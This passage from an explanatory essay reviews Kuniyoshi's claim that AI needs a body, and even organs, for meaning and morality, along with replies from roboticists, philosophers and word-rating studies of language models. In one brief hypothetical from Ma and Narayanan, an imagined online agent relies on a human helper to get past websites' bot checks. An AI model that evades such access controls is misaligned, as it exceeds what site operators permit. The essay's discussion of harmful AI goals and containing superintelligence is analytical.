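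Kuniyoshi also cites two studies of babies by Yasuhiro Kanakogi and colleagues. In the first, from 2017, six-month-olds preferred a character who stopped an act of aggression. In the second, from 2022, infants punished aggressors who had done nothing to the infants themselves. He stresses that nobody had taught them this in words, and calls it a different world from that of LLMs. He suspects that these preferences grow out of the body, the senses, movement and emotion, but says how they do so is "unsolved".

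The baby studies suggest that some moral preferences don't need language, but they are weaker evidence that those preferences depend on having a body. A six-month-old could have learned them from half a year of watching people. Liking a protector may also be closer to wanting a useful ally than to disapproving of violence. Even if babies get their first moral preferences without words, a machine might still get them from words.

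Kuniyoshi's remaining evidence concerns beauty. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, is part of the emotional system, and brain scans have found that it responds to both beauty and moral goodness. He cites studies in which injury to this region or stimulation of it changed people's moral or aesthetic judgements, and others in which seeing something beautiful changed people's empathy and moral choices. He connects this evidence to his argument about the organs by linking immorality to ugliness, and ugliness to nausea and disgust.

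The injury and stimulation studies are the most useful of these because they involve a change to the brain, not just a response in it. The scans show only that two judgements use the same region, and one region can have several functions. None of this work tested whether a mind without organs could make moral judgements. Disgust is also a poor guide to right and wrong, since people have felt it towards unfamiliar food and harmless strangers.

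There is another gap between feeling something as bad for oneself and recognising it as bad for somebody else. Kuniyoshi says we must first understand what others are doing, and he cites research linking infants' own actions to their ability to predict other people's. He puts his 1993 block-watching program on the same slide, with the caption "IJCAI93 Outstanding Paper Award". He ends the list by asking how this would lead to a judgement of good and bad, but he does not answer. He labels his final diagram, which joins organs, movement, emotion, beauty and morality, "outline of a hypothesis".

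*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) tries to bridge this gap in a different way. It suggests that an agent trying to stay viable in an unpredictable world may do better in the long run by increasing both its own and other agents' ability to act. Like Kuniyoshi, it suggests that robust alignment might emerge only in something that experiences bodily conditions. But it proposes building those conditions into reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF.

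*Artificial Persons* (2026) rejects the requirement for human-like experience. It judges an AI by whether its commitment to principles of justice holds up across a wide range of circumstances. Researchers can test this by repeatedly varying the circumstances, which they cannot do with a person, and people are also prone to self-deception and moral weakness. This is a serious challenge to Kuniyoshi, because having organs and a childhood has not stopped people from being cruel. He could reply that tests only sample the situations an AI will meet, and that he is concerned about those nobody thought to test. A bodiless system that kept passing unfamiliar tests would still considerably weaken his case that AI needs organs.

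### Deep learning in his own laboratory

Kuniyoshi does not object to deep learning as a technique. His laboratory has used it to teach robots to thread a needle and peel a banana. The method is deep imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions of a person operating the robot by remote control.

For the needle task, Heecheol Kim, Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2021) also recorded where the operator was looking. The robot used a coarse view of the whole scene to bring the thread near the needle, then a sharp view of the small area around the point of gaze to get it through the eye. For the banana task, the same three researchers (2024) had the network plan a whole movement at once when precision did not matter, and react moment by moment when it did. The robot that rocked to its feet worked in much the same way, since its movement could be loose except at one critical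 moment. According to Kuniyoshi's slide on the banana task, the training data comprised 180,000 episodes of behaviour.

These robots have bodies, but they learn by fitting a network to recorded examples, a kind of training he says can fail in situations the examples don't cover. He presents the work as part of research on understanding actions, not as a solution to the problem of morality. He objects to relying on data for everything, including values.

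### How much was new

Kuniyoshi anticipated most of this in his 2019 paper, more than three years before ChatGPT. He wrote that modelling how morality emerges in infants could show how to build it in at the base of a system, "not as a superficial rule-based or data-based mechanism". His example of a data-based system was an image-recognition network, but the criticism also fits RLHF, and he hardly had to change it. He also mentioned alignment with human values in the paper's introduction.

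Kuniyoshi's case changed mainly in how much prominence it gave morality. In 2019, morality appeared near the end, among "further issues". By 2025 it was in the title of the lecture, and the abstract opened with reliability and alignment. He also added the organ model, the material on beauty and the name "super-embodiment". One possible reason is that language models had made his older complaint less persuasive. The robots he criticised in 2007 had a small dictionary and fixed rules, while GPT could talk about almost anything, so it made more sense to ask whether people could trust what it said.

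Web searches found no newer statement of the argument from Kuniyoshi in 2026, but his group's developmental research has continued. In slides from December 2025, Kanazawa draws development as a chain from movement through communication to language and cognition, and asks whether researchers can concretely identify the interactions behind it.

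## How have others answered, and does the argument fit the AI of 2026?

Web searches found no reply that names Kuniyoshi. Even a long 2025 paper by three roboticists in Genoa cites no work led by him, though they want to raise robots much as he wants to raise a simulated fetus. The people in this section are therefore answering arguments like his rather than his specific version.

### Putting large models into robots

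One obvious response to the claim that AI needs a body is to give it one. *From Text to Motion* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which GPT-4 controlled a humanoid robot called Alter3. The robot could imitate ghosts and animals without extra training, apparently because the text GPT-4 had learned from contained so many descriptions of movement. This challenges the view that such knowledge can only come from moving. But the paper also says that language models "completely lack the perspective of development", and that without GPT-4, Alter3's spontaneous movements come from chaotic dynamics, as in Kuniyoshi's 12-legged robot.

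Tetsuya Ogata, who directs the Institute for AI and Robotics at Waseda University in Tokyo, works on the more recent version of this idea. In his March 2026 talk *A Consideration of Robot Foundation Models as Embodied Intelligence*, Ogata (2026) surveyed large networks that learn from many robot tasks and that engineers then adapt to a particular job. Many take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce movements. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the start-up Physical Intelligence make such models.

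Ogata's list of remaining problems closely resembles Kuniyoshi's. He asks whether language is the right foundation, and notes that robots still have to connect words with real experience (the symbol grounding problem). He also asks whether it is enough to train a large model and then adjust it, or whether robots have to keep learning, as in developmental robotics. Finally, he asks whether large models can react quickly enough. The main difference is that Ogata wants to solve these problems with large models already in place, while Kuniyoshi wants to start from development in the womb.

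Ogata's own method, deep predictive learning, ties a network closely to one body. At each moment the network receives the camera image and the robot's joint angles, and predicts both for the next moment:

(image now, angles now) → (image next, angles next)

The robot moves to the predicted angles, senses what happened and predicts again. One robot learned to unzip cloth bags from 36 demonstrations of about ten seconds each, whereas Ogata says imitation learning for handling objects can need thousands of demonstrations per task. People still provide the demonstrations, so the robot does not discover its own movements the way Kuniyoshi's fetus does.

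Hoffmann and Patni (2025) are less impressed with robots that run on large models. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, they call these robots only "weakly embodied" and argue that they inherit some problems of the rule-and-symbol programs of earlier decades. Kuniyoshi made a very similar complaint in 2007 about robots with ready-made dictionaries.

The Genoa roboticists go further. Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, compare two plans for building a robot that can work with people. One starts from a large model full of other people's knowledge. The other starts from a "baby" robot with a few basic abilities, which learns from its own experience and from human teachers. They prefer the baby, for several reasons:

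- **Coverage.** The possible combinations of places, tasks and actions are practically endless, so no set of recordings can sample them all. Robot arms that have learned from many demonstrations can fail badly when somebody moves the object slightly or changes the tablecloth.
- **Cause and effect.** A system that only observes can find that two things go together. A child who pushes a cup off a table finds out that pushing makes it fall.
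- **Teaching.** People would find it easier to understand and correct the mistakes of a robot that learned roughly as they did. They could also teach it whether to do something, and not only how.

The tablecloth is good evidence against relying on demonstrations alone. The point about cause and effect supports the need for interaction more than the need for a body, because an AI agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and reads the error message is also learning what its actions do. The baby robot is still mostly a plan. Sandini and his colleagues have worked on parts of it for more than a decade, but they say they are still some way from a framework that joins the parts.

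### Where words get their meaning

Tadahiro Taniguchi, who studies how symbols emerge among people and robots, agrees with Kuniyoshi that language models lack something, but he emphasizes the role of other people more. *大規模言語モデルが学ぶ「言語」を生む人間の意味生成の理解に向けて* (Taniguchi, 2023), an essay for a Japanese advertising journal, begins with a crying baby. The cry has no meaning by itself, but it comes to mean "I'm hungry" when the mother interprets it that way and feeds the baby. He argues that a string of characters likewise has meaning only for somebody who interprets it.

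Taniguchi and his colleagues have turned this into a game for robots. Two robots look at the same object, and each forms its own internal picture of it. One proposes a name. The other works out how probable its own picture would be if the proposed name were right, and compares that with the name it already uses. In the standard version of this rule, the chance of accepting the new name is:

min(1, P(picture | new name) / P(picture | old name))

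If the old name gives 0.5 and the new one 0.2, the listener switches 40% of the time. If the new name fits better, the listener always switches. The robots then swap roles and repeat this many times. Under certain conditions, they end up with shared names that combine what both have seen, though neither can observe the other's internal state.

Taniguchi suggests that human language grew in a similar way, from people with bodies who were trying to get by in the world together. A language model learns from the text they left behind. He compares it to a child who consumes what adults produce and pretends to know all about it. Kuniyoshi's account leaves it rather unclear how a system with no experience can talk so well. On Taniguchi's account, it can do so because the text it learns from contains other people's experience.

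Taniguchi sees value in the technology. He says learning language without a fixed task is more sensible than the approach it replaced, and he is now a director of AIRoA, an association chaired by Ogata that collects data for robot foundation models.

In March 2023, the roboticist Tetsunari Inamura tried out a different idea on social media, that ChatGPT might already have a body, namely the internet. Its senses would be the text that people write, its muscles the text it produces, and its environment all of humanity. Inamura offered this as a way of looking at things, prompted by Taniguchi's remark that it matters how one defines embodiment. *AIの身体性と記号創発システム* (2023), a page of another person's notes, preserves the posts.

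The internet is a poor candidate for an AI's body by Kuniyoshi's standard of stable constraints. It changes all the time, and it doesn't limit a model's output the way an elbow limits an arm. A better candidate might be the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, which affects everything it does. But people don't share that limit, so it would do little for the mutual understanding that Kuniyoshi hopes similar bodies will bring.

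### Whether every mind needs a body

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale thinks many embodiment arguments confuse what makes human thought possible with what limits all thought. In the interview *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, Wolfendale (2021) gives the example of hearing. People locate a noise partly by using the distance between their ears. It doesn't follow that every mind needs ears, or that people can't think about sound in ways that have nothing to do with ears.

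Wolfendale's main counterexample is mathematics. Smale's theorem implies that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing, if its surface can pass through itself. This is impossible with a real ball, and at first nobody could picture it. Several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually worked out how it could be done. Wolfendale saw no reason why humans and AIs couldn't work together on mathematics too, even though their bodies differ far more.

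In *Incarnation*, another interview, Wolfendale separates people who think living matter is special from those who care about the "lived body", meaning the body as a person acts through it. He asks whether the second group "really mean the spleen". Kuniyoshi does not fit neatly into either group. He is willing to simulate a body on a computer, so he does not seem to think a body must be made of living matter. But his super-embodiment includes internal organs. He could say that organs matter when the brain senses them, though this applies more clearly to a racing heart than to a spleen.

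Wolfendale's objection is compatible with Kuniyoshi's theory of human development. It implies that even if every human thought grew from a fetus moving in fluid, someone would still have to show that a machine couldn't develop thought in another way.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to describe such a route. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They call symbols grounded when they get their meaning from consistent, causal relations to something outside themselves. They argue that a digital environment can provide this grounding if it has stable rules and responds to what the agent does. They imagine a language model that earns money online by selling software, keeps notes in files and learns which products sell.

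Many biologists and roboticists would reply that this leaves out the reason for being intelligent at all. In their editorial *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many in these fields trace the breadth of human intelligence to the need to keep a body alive in changing and often hostile conditions. For Ma and Narayanan, survival is just a very difficult goal, and another sufficiently difficult goal could have the same effect.

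Their conclusion depends heavily on their definitions, as they admit. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, so an agent in a simulated world doesn't count as embodied. But Kuniyoshi cares about constraints, and a digital world with fixed rules has many. The imagined agent also has a human helper who gets past the checks that websites use to block bots, so it sometimes relies on someone who has a body.

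### Capability without a body

Ma and Narayanan conceded in January 2026 that the first intelligent AI would probably have a body. But they also pointed out that programs without bodies already play chess and Go better than any person, accurately predict the structures of proteins, and have discovered faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers).

The new ways of multiplying matter most here, because no one knew them beforehand, so no one could have given them to the program. People chose the problem, so the result doesn't quite pass Yamakawa's test of solving problems that the designers did not foresee. But it is no longer plausible that AI without a body can only recombine what people put into it.

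Some weaker versions of the capability claim remain. One is that language models learned what they know from people who had bodies. This is true and fits Taniguchi's account, but it concerns where the knowledge came from, not what the AI can do. Another is that games and mathematics are special cases, because their rules are exact and they require no physical interaction. General intelligence requires a wide range of abilities, so a program that does one thing well is not enough to show it. Language models are a better answer to this objection, since a single model can translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject.

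The strongest remaining version of the argument concerns physical work. The question is whether a model that learned mainly from text and video could make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a person if it were given a good robot. Ogata's list and the tablecloth problem suggest that this was still difficult in 2025 and early 2026. But that difficulty doesn't prove that a robot needs a childhood. People have hands because of evolution, and a robot might learn to use its own through more data, practice in simulation or some method nobody has tried.

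Some Japanese researchers already start from the premise of machines far beyond human ability. In *超知能のある社会* ("A Society with Superintelligence"), a set of slides for an engineering symposium, the computer scientist Hiroshi Maruyama (2025) asks whether people should contain such machines or embrace them. Containment means imposing rules, but he notes that it may be impossible to write rules without gaps and that some people may ignore them. If people instead embraced the machines, they would merge with them to form a higher civilisation, but might lose their individual identity and what makes them human.

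Maruyama doesn't discuss embodiment, but Kuniyoshi's programme could be seen as answering his question differently, by building machines that resemble people enough to need less containing. Maruyama also quotes Alan Turing's comparison of the mind to an onion. Each time we explain a mental ability mechanically, we may say it wasn't the real mind and peel off another layer, until perhaps nothing is left. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who says a machine doesn't "really" understand, including Kuniyoshi on GPT.

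### Understanding of touch and movement

Performance alone can't settle the claim about understanding, so researchers have tested the narrower question of whether models describe words as people do, especially words related to the body.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings of about 4,442 words from four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. They gave the models the same instructions that earlier researchers had given to people. Some scales measured qualities such as how exciting or pleasant a word was. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, or through actions of a particular body part.

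The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other. They did this for every model on every scale:

| Type of scale | Comparisons | No credible evidence that the model did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Senses | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Movement | 20 | 2 (10%) |

This is roughly what Kuniyoshi would predict, and Xu and colleagues conclude that real-world interaction is probably essential for a human-like grasp of sensation and action. But all six successes on senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had learned from pictures as well as text. On touch and on hand and arm movements, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with each other, even though it has no hands. This is less strange than it sounds, because a model that gives average answers can easily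 match a person better than another person with unusual opinions does.

GPT-4 also did fairly well on interoception, the sense that matters most to Kuniyoshi's later work. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 has organs, yet GPT-4 fell short of human agreement by only 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 1.84 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision, so pictures probably helped, though the models also differed in other ways.

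In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a model's success with text shows only that people have written much of their experience down, not that experience is unimportant. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions another study in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance, so a model can close part of the gap without a body.

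Newer models have a more interesting weakness. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to name four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and mere word associations. They then compared the pattern for each noun with the pattern in people's answers.

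The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37 with people, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models gave too many word associations and too few feelings, and larger models were not reliably better. When the researchers instead asked the models directly how strongly words relate to things like emotion, touch or morality, the best score rose to 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

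The models seem to have learned much of what people know about feelings but don't bring it up in the same way. This looks a little like the self-driving car with the sick passenger. A modern language model can say that a person who feels faint may need a doctor, but in the car it would have to recall this while carrying out another instruction. Listing associations is very different from driving, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes Kuniyoshi's complaint more precise than "GPT does not understand meaning".

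Both studies measure how closely models resemble people, so neither shows that models lack understanding altogether. A model could understand justice differently from the way people do. Xu and colleagues themselves cite research in which people with limited vision from birth represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

### Reliability in unfamiliar situations

Kuniyoshi's warnings about unforeseen situations have held up well, at least for robots. Robot arms that do impressive work in familiar settings can fail when the tablecloth is different, a change to which a person would adapt without effort. Sandini and colleagues add that large models struggle with height, relative position and what is within reach, especially in robots, though people master these ideas from early infancy.

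They expect a further problem in robots that run on large models. Such a robot has to combine knowledge from other people's data with what it senses itself, and may have no principle for choosing between them when they conflict. Suppose the model has learned that pan handles stay cool, but the robot's sensor detects a hot one. An engineer could program the robot to trust the sensor, but sensors fail too, so no fixed rule will always be right.

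These robots' failures fit Kuniyoshi's view that a machine can have a body and still miss what matters in a situation. The robots all have sensors and motors, so their failures would count against him if that were all he meant by embodiment, but he means more.

Others expect more from giving AI a body. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) describes a paper in *Neuron* in which a team of neuroscientists led from the University of Southern California argues that AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and be safer.

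A body by itself seems unlikely to stop an AI from pursuing a harmful goal. Markose and colleagues note in their editorial that clashes with human values are not unique to AI, because any society has to keep its members' conflicting goals in check. A body limits the damage a person can do by slowing them down and keeping them in one place, but engineers can limit an AI agent's speed and access directly.

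Kuniyoshi could reply that he wants values to develop from the beginning, along with everything else, and that he never proposed adding a body to a finished agent. An agent that had grown up among people might have a better sense of what "yes, go ahead" covers. Sandini and colleagues similarly think that writing universal ethical rules for a system that learned offline may be impossible, and suggest that a robot could instead learn right and wrong by example, as a child does in a family. They also point out that people can train dogs, which learn through physical interaction even though communication is difficult. But a dog's body is very different from a person's, so if the comparison holds, the social part of an upbringing may matter more than having human organs.
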